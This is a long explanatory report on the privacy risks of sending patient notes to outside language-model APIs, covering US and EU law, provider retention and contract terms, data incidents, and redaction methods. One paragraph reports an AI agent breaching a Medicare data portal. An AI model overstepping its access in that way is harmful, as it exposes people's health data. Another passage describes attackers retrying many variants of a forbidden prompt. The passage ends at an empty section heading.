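# Privacy Risks of Sending Patient Data to External Language-Model APIs

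## Patient data, identifiers and the route to an outside model

Hospitals and clinics use large language models, programs that read and write text, to summarise visits, draft letters, suggest diagnoses and search a patient's history. The strongest models run only on computers that their developers or large cloud firms control. A clinic uses them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another and get a reply. The model can only work on text it receives, so the request carries the patient's information out of the clinic. Several firms may handle that text before the answer comes back, and some may keep a copy.

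*Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 464 studies that had used real patient data with language models. Of these, 69 used an external cloud service, 72 a cloud deployment and 70 a local one. Another 188 did not report where the model ran, and in 57 the reviewers could not tell. In 178 studies (38.4%), the researchers did not report whether they had taken effective measures to protect the data, though some may have done so.

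### An invented note

A short note, with a fictitious patient, town and clinic, shows what is at stake:

> Helen Tolliver (record no. 4471920) is a 52-year-old woman with acromegaly, a falconer from Aldermere, Vermont. She attended Larch Street Clinic on 3 March 2026 after a ferry collision.

Acromegaly is a rare disorder in which the body makes too much growth hormone, usually because of a benign tumour in the pituitary gland.

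The name and the record number are direct identifiers because each refers to one person. The patient's age, sex, occupation and diagnosis are quasi-identifiers. Many people share any one of these details, but very few share all of them. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the federal health privacy rules, cites estimates of how many people such combinations single out. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code (the US postal code) single out about 0.04% of US residents. Full date of birth, sex and the five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

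### What US law protects

The main US law on patient data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), and its most relevant part here is the Privacy Rule. The rule protects information about a person's condition, care or payment for care when it can be tied to that person, and calls it protected health information (PHI). A name that is not PHI in a telephone directory becomes PHI on a clinic's patient list, because the list shows that the person received care there.

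HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, most health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. A business associate is an outside person or firm that uses PHI to do work for a covered entity. A company that runs a language model on a hospital's notes is a business associate, so the hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA) before it sends any PHI. The BAA is a contract that limits what the company may do with the data. If Helen Tolliver pastes her own note into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not apply to the chatbot's owner.

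A BAA does not allow the hospital to send unlimited PHI. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets a "minimum necessary" standard. For most purposes other than disclosure to a clinician treating the patient, a covered entity must limit PHI to what the task reasonably requires, and it may not disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. Software that attaches a patient's whole chart to every question is hard to justify under that standard.

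The alternative is to de-identify the text first. Once a record meets the Privacy Rule's standard for de-identification, the rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure, and the hospital needs no BAA to send it. The rule provides two methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. HHS accepts that some risk of identification remains even when the hospital applies either method properly.

### Safe Harbor

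Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 categories of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone and fax numbers, email and internet addresses, Social Security numbers, and the numbers of medical records, insurance memberships, accounts, licences, vehicles and devices. The categories also include fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs.

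The hospital must delete every geographic unit smaller than a state, except that it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover holds more than 20,000 people. Otherwise it must replace those digits with 000. HHS lists 17 prefixes that must be replaced, based on the 2000 census, including 059 in the north-eastern corner of Vermont, and tells hospitals to use newer census figures where they exist. The hospital may keep only the year of any date tied to the patient. It may keep ages up to 89 but must combine higher ages into a single group of 90 or older.

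The last category is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The guidance gives the example of an occupation recorded as the current president of a named state university. A hospital also cannot keep parts of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. It may replace the name with a code so that staff can match the model's answer to the right chart. The code must not be derived from information about the patient, and the hospital must not disclose the key.

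Removing all 18 categories does not satisfy Safe Harbor if the hospital has actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. HHS reads this condition narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. Its examples include a multiple birth so unusual that the news media covered it, and a recipient who would recognise a relative from a distinctive series of operations. A hospital that has read studies on re-identification, which means working out which person a de-identified record describes, can still rely on Safe Harbor if it knows of no specific way in which the record would identify the patient.

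Applied to the invented note, the method gives the following result.

| Detail | Treatment under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Helen Tolliver; record no. 4471920 | Remove |
| 52-year-old woman | Keep |
| Falconer | Keep, unless it amounts to a unique characteristic |
| Aldermere, Vermont | Remove the town, keep the state |
| Acromegaly | Keep |
| Larch Street Clinic | Open to argument |
| 3 March 2026 | Keep only the year |
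| Ferry collision | Keep, unless the clinic knows that it would identify the patient |

The clinic could therefore send out a note about a 52-year-old female falconer from Vermont with acromegaly who needed care after a ferry collision in 2026. "Falconer" is less revealing than the title of a university president, since Vermont may have more than one falconer. If the clinic knew she was the only one, the catch-all would require it to delete the word. The ferry collision could also identify her, since local newspapers would probably have reported it. A clinic that had seen a report naming the injured falconer could hardly deny actual knowledge that the note could identify her.

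The clinic's name is harder to classify. HHS does not require hospitals to remove the names of providers or staff. But Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* that the names of hospitals and buildings fall under the catch-all, because a specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a child with cancer. That goes further than the examples in the guidance, most of which concern a feature that identifies one person by itself. The danger they describe is still real, and a cautious clinic would delete the name.

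Free text makes de-identification more difficult. The Safe Harbor rule applies equally to a database field and to a sentence in a doctor's narrative, but only the field has a label. In an HHS example, an intake note includes the words "Newark, NJ" with no indication of whether this is the patient's home, a previous doctor's office or the scene of a car accident, and the hospital may leave the words in. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor was designed for tables of data and does not remove remarks such as a pregnant patient's love of dressage, from which a reader can guess at sex, age and wealth.

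### Expert Determination and the limited data set

Expert Determination replaces the list with a judgement about risk. A person with suitable statistical or scientific experience must conclude that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and does not require the expert to hold a particular academic degree. Some experts put an end date on their findings because computing power and public data change.

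An expert typically asks how stable each detail is over time, whether it also appears in a source that includes names, and how far it sets the patient apart. Blood glucose is a poor identifier because it varies and rarely appears in public, while date of birth is a strong one by all three criteria. Where the risk is too high, the expert can delete a value, make it less specific or alter it slightly. In the invented note, "falconer" might become "works with animals" and "ferry collision" might become "transport accident". Safe Harbor would not ordinarily require either change. These changes make the note less informative, and the lost details may be clinically relevant if, for example, the patient's injuries are related to handling falcons.

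US law also has a halfway category, the limited data set. It omits names, record numbers and most other direct identifiers but may keep towns, ZIP codes and full dates, so the invented note could keep Aldermere and 3 March. A limited data set is still PHI, and a covered entity may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, with a recipient who agrees not to identify anyone.

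### Pseudonymised data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and gives health data extra protection. It has no list of 18 identifiers. A clinic pseudonymises a record when it replaces the name with a code and keeps the key separately under proper safeguards. European lawyers long disagreed about whether such a record is still personal data when held by someone without the key.

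The leading case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, held that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have told the people concerned. The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data stay personal because a key to the codes exists somewhere.

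The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) rejected that general proposition but sided with the EDPS on the duty to inform. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the safeguards nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking against other information. These conditions appear in the full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces. If the recipient passes the data on to someone who can identify the commenters, the data count as personal for that transfer and afterwards. The duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on the collecting body's position at the time of collection. The ruling concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but the Court gives "personal data" the same meaning there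 as in the GDPR.

A European clinic that sent out a coded version of the falconer's note would therefore still hold personal data and would have to tell patients about the model provider. Whether the provider also held personal data would depend largely on whether it could identify the patient by cross-checking the note against other information. The patient's unusual occupation, rare disease and newsworthy accident make that hard to rule out.

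In the judgment, the Court did not decide whether the GDPR's duties for processors, firms that handle data on a client's behalf, apply to a processor without the key. This matters because most model providers act as processors. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, sets out two readings. On the first, the provider holds no personal data and might even reuse the text for training. On the second, the text is personal data for the provider because its client can identify the patient. The second reading fits the role of a processor better, but no court has settled the point.

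EU lawmakers and regulators are still working on the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a recipient-by-recipient test into the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, an October 2026 news article, that the member states prefer to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follows the Court's approach. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that one data set can be anonymous in one organisation's hands and personal in another's.

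### The path of a request

Suppose a doctor at Larch Street Clinic asks the records software to draft a referral letter. The software first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt contains the doctor's instruction and the note, and often other material such as earlier visits, laboratory results, a scanned letter the doctor attached, and passages the software fetched from stored records. Deleting the patient's name from the note still leaves it at the head of the scanned letter. Many APIs keep no memory between requests, so in a longer exchange the software resends the earlier messages with each request.

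The prompt travels over an encrypted connection, so outsiders cannot read it on the way. The provider's servers decrypt it on arrival because the model ordinarily needs readable text. The reply usually repeats details about the patient and may add inferences, such as a probable pituitary tumour, so it is as sensitive as the prompt. If the model can search the web, its queries may also send some of those details to a search company.

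Each system that handles a request may log it. The clinic's software may do so for audits, a cloud platform for billing and troubleshooting, and the provider to detect abuse. Some logs hold only a time and a token count, but others hold the whole prompt and reply and can remain for weeks or years after the visit.

Palacios and colleagues used one such route when they sent 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital to eight models and asked each model to find the identifiers in the notes. The models came from six developers, but all ran on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, under a BAA that barred keeping prompts and outputs or training on them. The paper describes the data as having stayed within the institutional environment. That is fair in a legal sense, but the computing took place on Amazon's machines.

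### Embeddings and retrieval

Patient text can also leave the clinic before anyone asks a question. Many systems use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from the patient's own records. To make the collection searchable by meaning, the software splits the records into passages and sends each one to an embedding API. A model there turns the passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

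The usual measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths when drawn as arrows. The result approaches 1 as the arrows come closer to pointing the same way. A search for "hawk handler with a pituitary tumour" could therefore find the falconer's note even though the two share no important words.

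The software stores the embeddings in a vector database, which finds the ones closest to a new embedding. The database commonly also holds the original passages and patient numbers, and an outside firm may host it. When the doctor asks a question, the software sends it to the embedding API too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the language model's prompt. One question can therefore involve an embedding provider, a database host and a model provider, each with its own terms.

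An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, so it is a mistake to guard embeddings less carefully than the notes, as some systems do. The Safe Harbor list has no entry for embeddings. The nearest HHS guidance covers codes that a computer derives from patient information. A hospital must generally remove these codes, and even a scrambled code counts as identifying if the recipient could work back from it to the original information. By that reasoning, a hospital should not assume that the embedding of an unredacted note is de-identified.

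### Who might see the data

The provider's staff may read prompts when they investigate abuse or trace a fault. Subcontractors, such as the cloud firm that hosts the model, may also hold copies. Intruders may break into the provider's systems, steal the clinic's API key, or find a vector database left open to the internet. Courts can order a company to preserve or hand over records it holds, whatever its normal deletion schedule. Other users may see a patient's details through a software fault or a shared search index that does not check who is asking. If a provider trains a later model on the text, that model may repeat parts of it to strangers.

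These people differ in what they already know. A contractor who grew up near Aldermere might recognize the patient in the redacted note from the word "falconer" alone, while an engineer in another country who came across the note would need to search for the patient.

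## What a provider keeps and what a contract restrains

The number of people at a provider who could read the falconer's note depends largely on how long the provider keeps it. The retention period varies with the company, the account type, the model and sometimes a setting in the request.

### From arrival to deletion

Another company's servers may process the text of a request before the model's developer does. OpenAI uses subcontractors to run its API, and the network company Cloudflare decrypts the requests that customers send to OpenAI's regional addresses for the United States and Europe. The text then goes to the model, and most providers also run it through a classifier, a program that sorts text automatically, to look for signs of misuse. Doctors write about overdoses, assaults and dangerous infections, so a hospital cannot assume that the classifier will never flag its notes.

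OpenAI divides what it stores into abuse-monitoring logs and application state. The logs may hold prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation, and it often outlasts the logs. An uploaded file stays until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer set. OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for sending prompts, saves each reply for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

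Providers let staff read some of this material. When Microsoft's systems detect signs of abuse on Azure, its cloud platform, the company may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review. AI models normally review the sample first, without storing the text. If a person needs to look, an authorised employee retrieves individual requests from a secured workstation after a manager approves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its staff no access by default. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers who can open flagged conversations, and a log of each access that the reviewers cannot alter.

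Providers do not normally train on business customers' text. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023. Microsoft and Anthropic make similar commitments, and Google's, described in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, covers every model that the platform manages, including previews. Amazon has long made the same promise for Bedrock. A hospital can still permit training, so an administrator could undo the protection by agreeing to share data in return for a discount or an early feature.

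### Consumer accounts and business services

Personal accounts have looser terms. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?* In August 2025 it set a separate retention period of up to five years for people who let it train on their chats. OpenAI also trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns the setting off. For API customers, Anthropic automatically deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for stored files, policy enforcement and legal duties.

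Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic signs a BAA for personal plans, and paying for a business plan does not guarantee one. OpenAI offers no BAA for ChatGPT Business, but it does for ChatGPT for Healthcare, for a version aimed at individual clinicians, and for Enterprise accounts with a "Regulated Workspace". Anthropic's BAA does not cover its standard Enterprise plan until the organisation's primary owner turns on the HIPAA setting and accepts the agreement. A doctor with a company login could therefore reasonably but wrongly believe that the hospital's contract covers their chats.

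The five main business services compare as follows.

| Service | What it keeps by default | Who may read it | BAA | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs for up to 30 days; stored files and conversations for longer | OpenAI staff checking for misuse | Yes | By approval |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days; flagged content for up to 2 years | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for flagged content | Yes | On request, but not normally for the newest models |
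| Google Cloud | Prompt logs for up to 90 days, for customers on the standard terms | Google staff, for flagged prompts | Yes | Customer must take several steps |
| Microsoft Azure | Prompts selected for human review | Microsoft staff, for flagged patterns of use | Included in the standard terms | By approval, for larger customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for many models; up to 30 days for some | Amazon staff, for certain models | Yes | A customer setting, with exceptions by model |

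Google's entry covers its models outside the categories it calls "Google Frontier Models" and "Advanced AI". Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging, but not those on the ordinary online terms. Microsoft's privacy page gives no retention period for its review store, and only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can turn the storage off. Large hospital systems can usually obtain such terms, but a three-doctor practice that signed up online may have the same patients' notes stored for weeks.

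### Features outside the agreement

A provider's BAA covers specific features of its service, and these differ between providers. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists embeddings, uploaded files, batch jobs and vector stores (its hosted vector databases) as covered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes uploaded files, batch jobs and code execution, and the Anthropic API rejects requests that use them when the customer has the HIPAA setting. A hospital that moved a retrieval system from one company to the other might have to rebuild it.

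Anthropic's agreement covers its basic web search tool. OpenAI's agreement can cover a search of pages that OpenAI has already stored, but it does not cover live web search through the API. Neither agreement covers the outside firms that customers connect to the model, such as a calendar or document service, which receive the data under their own terms.

Patient details can also reach a provider outside the prompt. Both companies tell customers to keep PHI out of support requests, so a technician who attaches a screenshot containing PHI to a bug report can breach the terms. Anthropic also warns about schemas, the templates that tell a model which fields to fill in. It caches schemas separately from the conversation, without the same protection. If the clinic's developer wrote a schema that listed current patients as the allowed values for a "name" field, Helen Tolliver's name would be stored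 in that cache.

Whether a BAA covers a request can depend on account settings as well as on the features used. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) makes the customer responsible for sending PHI only through accounts and projects that have a special retention control switched on. If a developer tests new software on patient notes with a key from an ordinary project, the BAA does not cover those notes, even though the hospital has signed it.

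OpenAI's November 2024 agreement let API customers send PHI only to endpoints (the separate addresses for each kind of request) that could run without retention. The current list of permitted endpoints includes some that keep data until the customer deletes it. A BAA with OpenAI therefore no longer implies that the company stores nothing, and a hospital that wants no data stored has to choose its endpoints accordingly.

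### What "zero" leaves behind

Zero data retention is a provider's commitment not to store prompts and outputs after it responds. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it on request. OpenAI also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' text out of its abuse-monitoring logs but does not stop API features from storing it.

Providers can keep some data even under the stronger option. OpenAI may hold an encrypted cache of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the request, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text. It may keep safety metadata indefinitely, such as dates, counts and the classifier's confidence scores, but this metadata must not include the customer's text. It also scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected match for manual review. The scan could mistakenly flag a children's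 clinic's photographs of injuries or skin conditions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years under either zero retention or its HIPAA arrangement.

Customers who have only a zero-retention arrangement can also lose its protection without noticing, because Anthropic does not block them from using features that store data. If an engineer submits a night's discharge notes as a batch job, Anthropic keeps them for 29 days.

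Zero retention is even less available for the newest models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Customers with zero retention cannot use them unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice.

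The argument for retention is reasonable, but it means the provider stores patients' notes to catch other people's misuse. The hospital can avoid this by using an older model, or it can accept the 30 days under a BAA. HIPAA does not require zero retention, and Anthropic advises customers with PHI to use its HIPAA arrangement, which relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, without adding zero retention. Still, deletion protects data better than any access control, because data the provider has deleted cannot leak or turn up in a lawsuit.

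Amazon's terms for Claude Fable 5 changed within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that hospitals and other Bedrock customers who wanted the model had to choose a mode that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review. Data for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside Amazon's systems. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps the text for up to 30 days and its own staff may review it, but it no longer sends the text to Anthropic.

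The old mode is still available as a setting and gives Amazon a permission it does not use "today", so a hospital that selected it in June would do well to switch to the newer one. Amazon's pages also differ on how much Amazon staff may read. The retention guide allows review of any request to Fable 5, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions only traffic that a classifier has flagged. A hospital should get the narrower version in writing.

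### What a BAA obliges a provider to do

HIPAA sets the minimum contents of a BAA, and providers write the rest. OpenAI's November 2024 agreement is a useful example because its full text is public, though the company has since changed the list of services its BAA covers.

The agreement lets OpenAI use PHI to deliver the service, manage its own business and meet legal duties. It may not use PHI in ways that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital did the same. OpenAI must protect electronic PHI with appropriate safeguards under HIPAA's Security Rule, and bind any subcontractor that handles PHI to the same restrictions. It must report unauthorised uses and security incidents "promptly". HIPAA requires a business associate to report a breach no later than 60 days after discovering it, and the hospital must then tell the patients. After the agreement ends, OpenAI must certify, if the hospital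 asks in writing, that it has returned or destroyed the PHI.

Some clauses put duties back on the hospital. In one, the hospital declares that all PHI it sends is the minimum OpenAI needs, so if its software attaches a whole chart to a question about one blood test, OpenAI can point to that declaration. In another, the hospital promises that it has any patient consent the law requires. The hospital must also match each answer to the right patient.

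The agreement caps OpenAI's total liability at $1 million or three times what the customer paid and owed over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If a leak exposed 100,000 patients of a hospital that spent $50,000 a year, the cap would be $1 million, or $10 per patient, to cover notification letters, legal fees and any claims. The addendum sets no matching cap on the hospital's liability to OpenAI.

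Most clinics buy a product from a health software company, which buys the model from a cloud firm, so they sign nothing with the model's developer. Microsoft's *HIPAA overview* explains that such a clinic needs a BAA with the software company but not with Microsoft, because the software company has its own BAA with Microsoft. Microsoft's agreement applies automatically through its standard licence terms, and Microsoft does not accept a customer's own version. Larch Street Clinic may therefore depend on contracts that it has never read and cannot negotiate.

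A BAA does not certify that a system complies with the law. HHS runs no certification programme for cloud providers, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon all leave compliance to the customer. Amazon Bedrock is on AWS's list of *HIPAA Eligible Services*, which a hospital may use for PHI once it has signed an agreement. Inclusion does not mean the hospital has configured the service correctly.

A BAA allocates duties and liability, and HHS can penalise a business associate directly for breaking many of HIPAA's rules. But the provider's computers must still read the note to answer the question. Redaction can remove some of the content beforehand, and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from a machine's operator, can restrict who sees the rest, but the contract alone does neither. OpenAI's agreement also lets the company disclose PHI when the law requires it.

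### The preservation order of 2025

A copyright lawsuit tested that limit. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for training on its articles and suspected that people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled stories might delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule and its users' own deletions.

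OpenAI told users that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests made under zero retention. The zero-retention requests left no logs to preserve. OpenAI did store Enterprise chats. These were exempt because the judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that she did not mean to include them, and a judge in another case could include such chats.

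Under the November 2024 agreement, hospitals could send PHI only through zero-retention endpoints and ChatGPT Enterprise, so the order did not cover data from hospitals that followed the agreement. A doctor who pasted the falconer's note into a personal account and deleted the chat an hour later did not have that protection. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and it resumed its usual deletion schedule, but it kept some data from April to September under legal restrictions.

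The court then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The sample excluded business and API traffic. No reported order in this litigation has required OpenAI to hand over a hospital's prompts, but a similar order could cover data that OpenAI now stores under its broader BAA.

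### Leaks, intrusions and a bankruptcy

In November 2025 an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study how people browsed its API website. The data included the names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers of API customers. OpenAI said that the intruder did not obtain prompts, replies, passwords, API keys or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel. For a hospital, the main danger was that an attacker who knew which of its developers managed the account could steal an API key by sending that person a convincing email that appeared to come from OpenAI. Such an attack is plausible, but none was reported.

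In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and chat histories in readable form. Anyone could have read the logs, although Wiz did not establish how many people had. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The same week, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said that European law did not apply to it. Neither event concerned hospital records, but the first shows how an ordinary configuration error can expose stored prompts.

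In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Australia's prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A BAA between a hospital and OpenAI would not have prevented the breach, because the government ran the portal. Still, the delay gives hospitals a reason to ask for a contract that sets a reporting deadline in days instead of one that only requires OpenAI to report "promptly".

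None of these incidents exposed prompts that a hospital had sent under a BAA. This is limited reassurance, because a business associate reports a breach to its customer, and a small breach may never reach the press.

Data can also change hands when a company fails. Character.AI, which let users talk to invented companions, announced bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the court still has to approve the sale. Character.AI has said that the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

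A consumer service such as Character.AI generally falls outside HIPAA, but a provider that holds a hospital's PHI under a BAA may not sell it without the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions. If the provider were failing, the hospital would still have to find out quickly what it had stored and ask for the data to be deleted while the provider still had employees to do it.

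## How redaction software works and what it misses

Redaction software searches a note for identifiers and deletes or replaces them before the note leaves the clinic. Unlike a contract, it can keep a patient's name off the API provider's computers, but only if it detects the name.

### Recall and precision

To test a redaction program, researchers run it on notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. Each marked stretch of text, such as a name or a date, is a span, and together the spans form an answer key. A span that the program removes is a true positive (TP), and a span that it leaves in the text is a false negative (FN). If the program removes ordinary text by mistake, that is a false positive (FP). Two ratios summarise the result:

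recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of true identifiers that the program catches, and precision is the share of its removals that are correct. Suppose the answer key for the falconer's note lists five identifiers: the patient's name, the record number, the town, the clinic's name and the date. If a program removed all of them except the clinic's name, and also deleted "acromegaly" and "ferry", its recall would be 4/5, or 80%, and its precision 4/6, or 67%.

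Low recall exposes the patient, and low precision removes clinical content that the outside model may need. Raising one usually lowers the other. For example, deleting the whole note would give perfect recall but very low precision. Many papers also report F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only when both are high. Because F1 counts a leaked surname the same as a needlessly deleted drug dose, a hospital that wants to protect patients should look at recall first.

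### How programs find identifiers

The simplest programs use patterns and dictionaries. A pattern describes the shape of an identifier, such as the digits and hyphens of a telephone number, and a dictionary lists common names and places. These programs are fast, and a technician can see exactly why they deleted a word. But they take little account of context, so a program whose dictionary lists Falconer as a surname could delete Helen Tolliver's occupation. Burkin (2026) ran Philter, a well-known program of this type, on a collection of intensive-care nursing notes in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*. Philter caught 91.5% of the identifiers, but only about one in 15 of its deletions was correct.

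A hospital can do better by searching each note for details it already holds about that patient. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, that combines this lookup with pattern matching and achieved recall and precision of 98%. The lookup would find "Tolliver" but not the name of a neighbour who drove her to the clinic.

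Trained name-recognition models learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. They use the surrounding words to label each word as part of a name, a date, another identifier or none of these, so they can learn to distinguish "Dr Falconer" from "a falconer". Training examples are scarce because few people outside a patient's clinical team may see unredacted notes, and Ford and colleagues point out that developers have often relied on a single public collection. These models are small enough to run quickly. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 2,048 words per second for a version of BERT, a widely used small language model, and 10 for the much larger Llama-70B.

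Large language models can redact notes from written instructions, without special training. The prompt lists the kinds of identifier to remove, usually with examples. Some systems ask the model to return the whole note with the identifiers replaced, but the model may then reword or cut short the rest. Burkin's toolkit, DeidSharp, asks only for a list of identifiers. Ordinary code then searches the note for each one and discards any that do not appear there.

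Layered systems run several detectors and remove whatever any of them finds. DeidSharp combines patterns, a trained model and a language model, Gemma 4, that runs on a single workstation. On the nursing notes that Burkin used to tune it, patterns alone caught 25.7% of identifiers, the trained model 87.0% and the language model 95.6%. The trained model and the language model together caught 98.7%, mainly because the trained model found place names that the language model missed. Precision fell from 87.6% for the language model alone to 57.1% for the pair. If any layer fails, DeidSharp returns nothing, so a crashed detector cannot let an unredacted note through.

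Having the same model check its own findings is less useful. When Burkin tried this, the language model rejected so many true identifiers that recall fell by about 25 percentage points. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 designs with several steps or several models, and none had a better F1 than a single well-written prompt. They argue that rereading the same note gives a model no new information.

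### Placeholders and substitutes

A program can replace an identifier with a placeholder, such as "[NAME]", or with a realistic substitute, such as "Joan Carver". Placeholders make missed identifiers easy to spot. If a note contains "[NAME]" eight times and "Tolliver" once, any reader can see that "Tolliver" is real. Realistic substitutes, a method researchers call "hiding in plain sight", keep a missed name from standing out. Stanford's medical centre uses this method for research notes, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*.

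Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes works less well when the program uses the same substitute throughout a note. If a note mentions Joan Carver eight times and Helen Tolliver once, a reader can infer that Helen Tolliver is the real name the program missed. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, tested a program that, at each mention, repeats the previous substitute half the time and otherwise draws a new one. They simulated random misses in real hospital notes and counted a leak only when the real value appeared more often than the most repeated substitute. With a detector that missed one identifier in 1,000, the share of documents with a leak was 27.1% under constant substitution and 0.1% with the program they tested.

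Changing a patient's substitute name at each mention makes a missed name harder to pick out, but it can also make the patient look like several people to a model reading the note. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing tool that replaced one doctor's name, written as "Jon Smith" and later as "J Smith", with "Morgan Blake" and "B Cooper". The tool also gave the patient a 1980 birth date but kept a remark about a 50th birthday in a note from 2023. A clinic that wants a usable referral letter therefore has good reason to keep substitutes constant within a request, even though a missed name will then be easier to pick out. It must also keep a private list of the replacements to restore the real details in the reply.

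Substitutes also have to look natural. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) found that very standard invented values, such as those produced by the popular software library Faker, are easier to detect than real identifiers. An attacker could use that difference to tell them apart.

If the software misses a real name such as "Tolliver", the name stays in the provider's copy of the note, and anyone who searches the logs for it will find it, however convincing the invented names around it are. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tried to undo substitution by comparing how often each invented name occurred with how common real names are. They tested this attack on medical letters, court judgments, news and email. The comparison identified nobody, and the only names the attack got right were ones the detectors had missed.

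### The Texas Children's Hospital study

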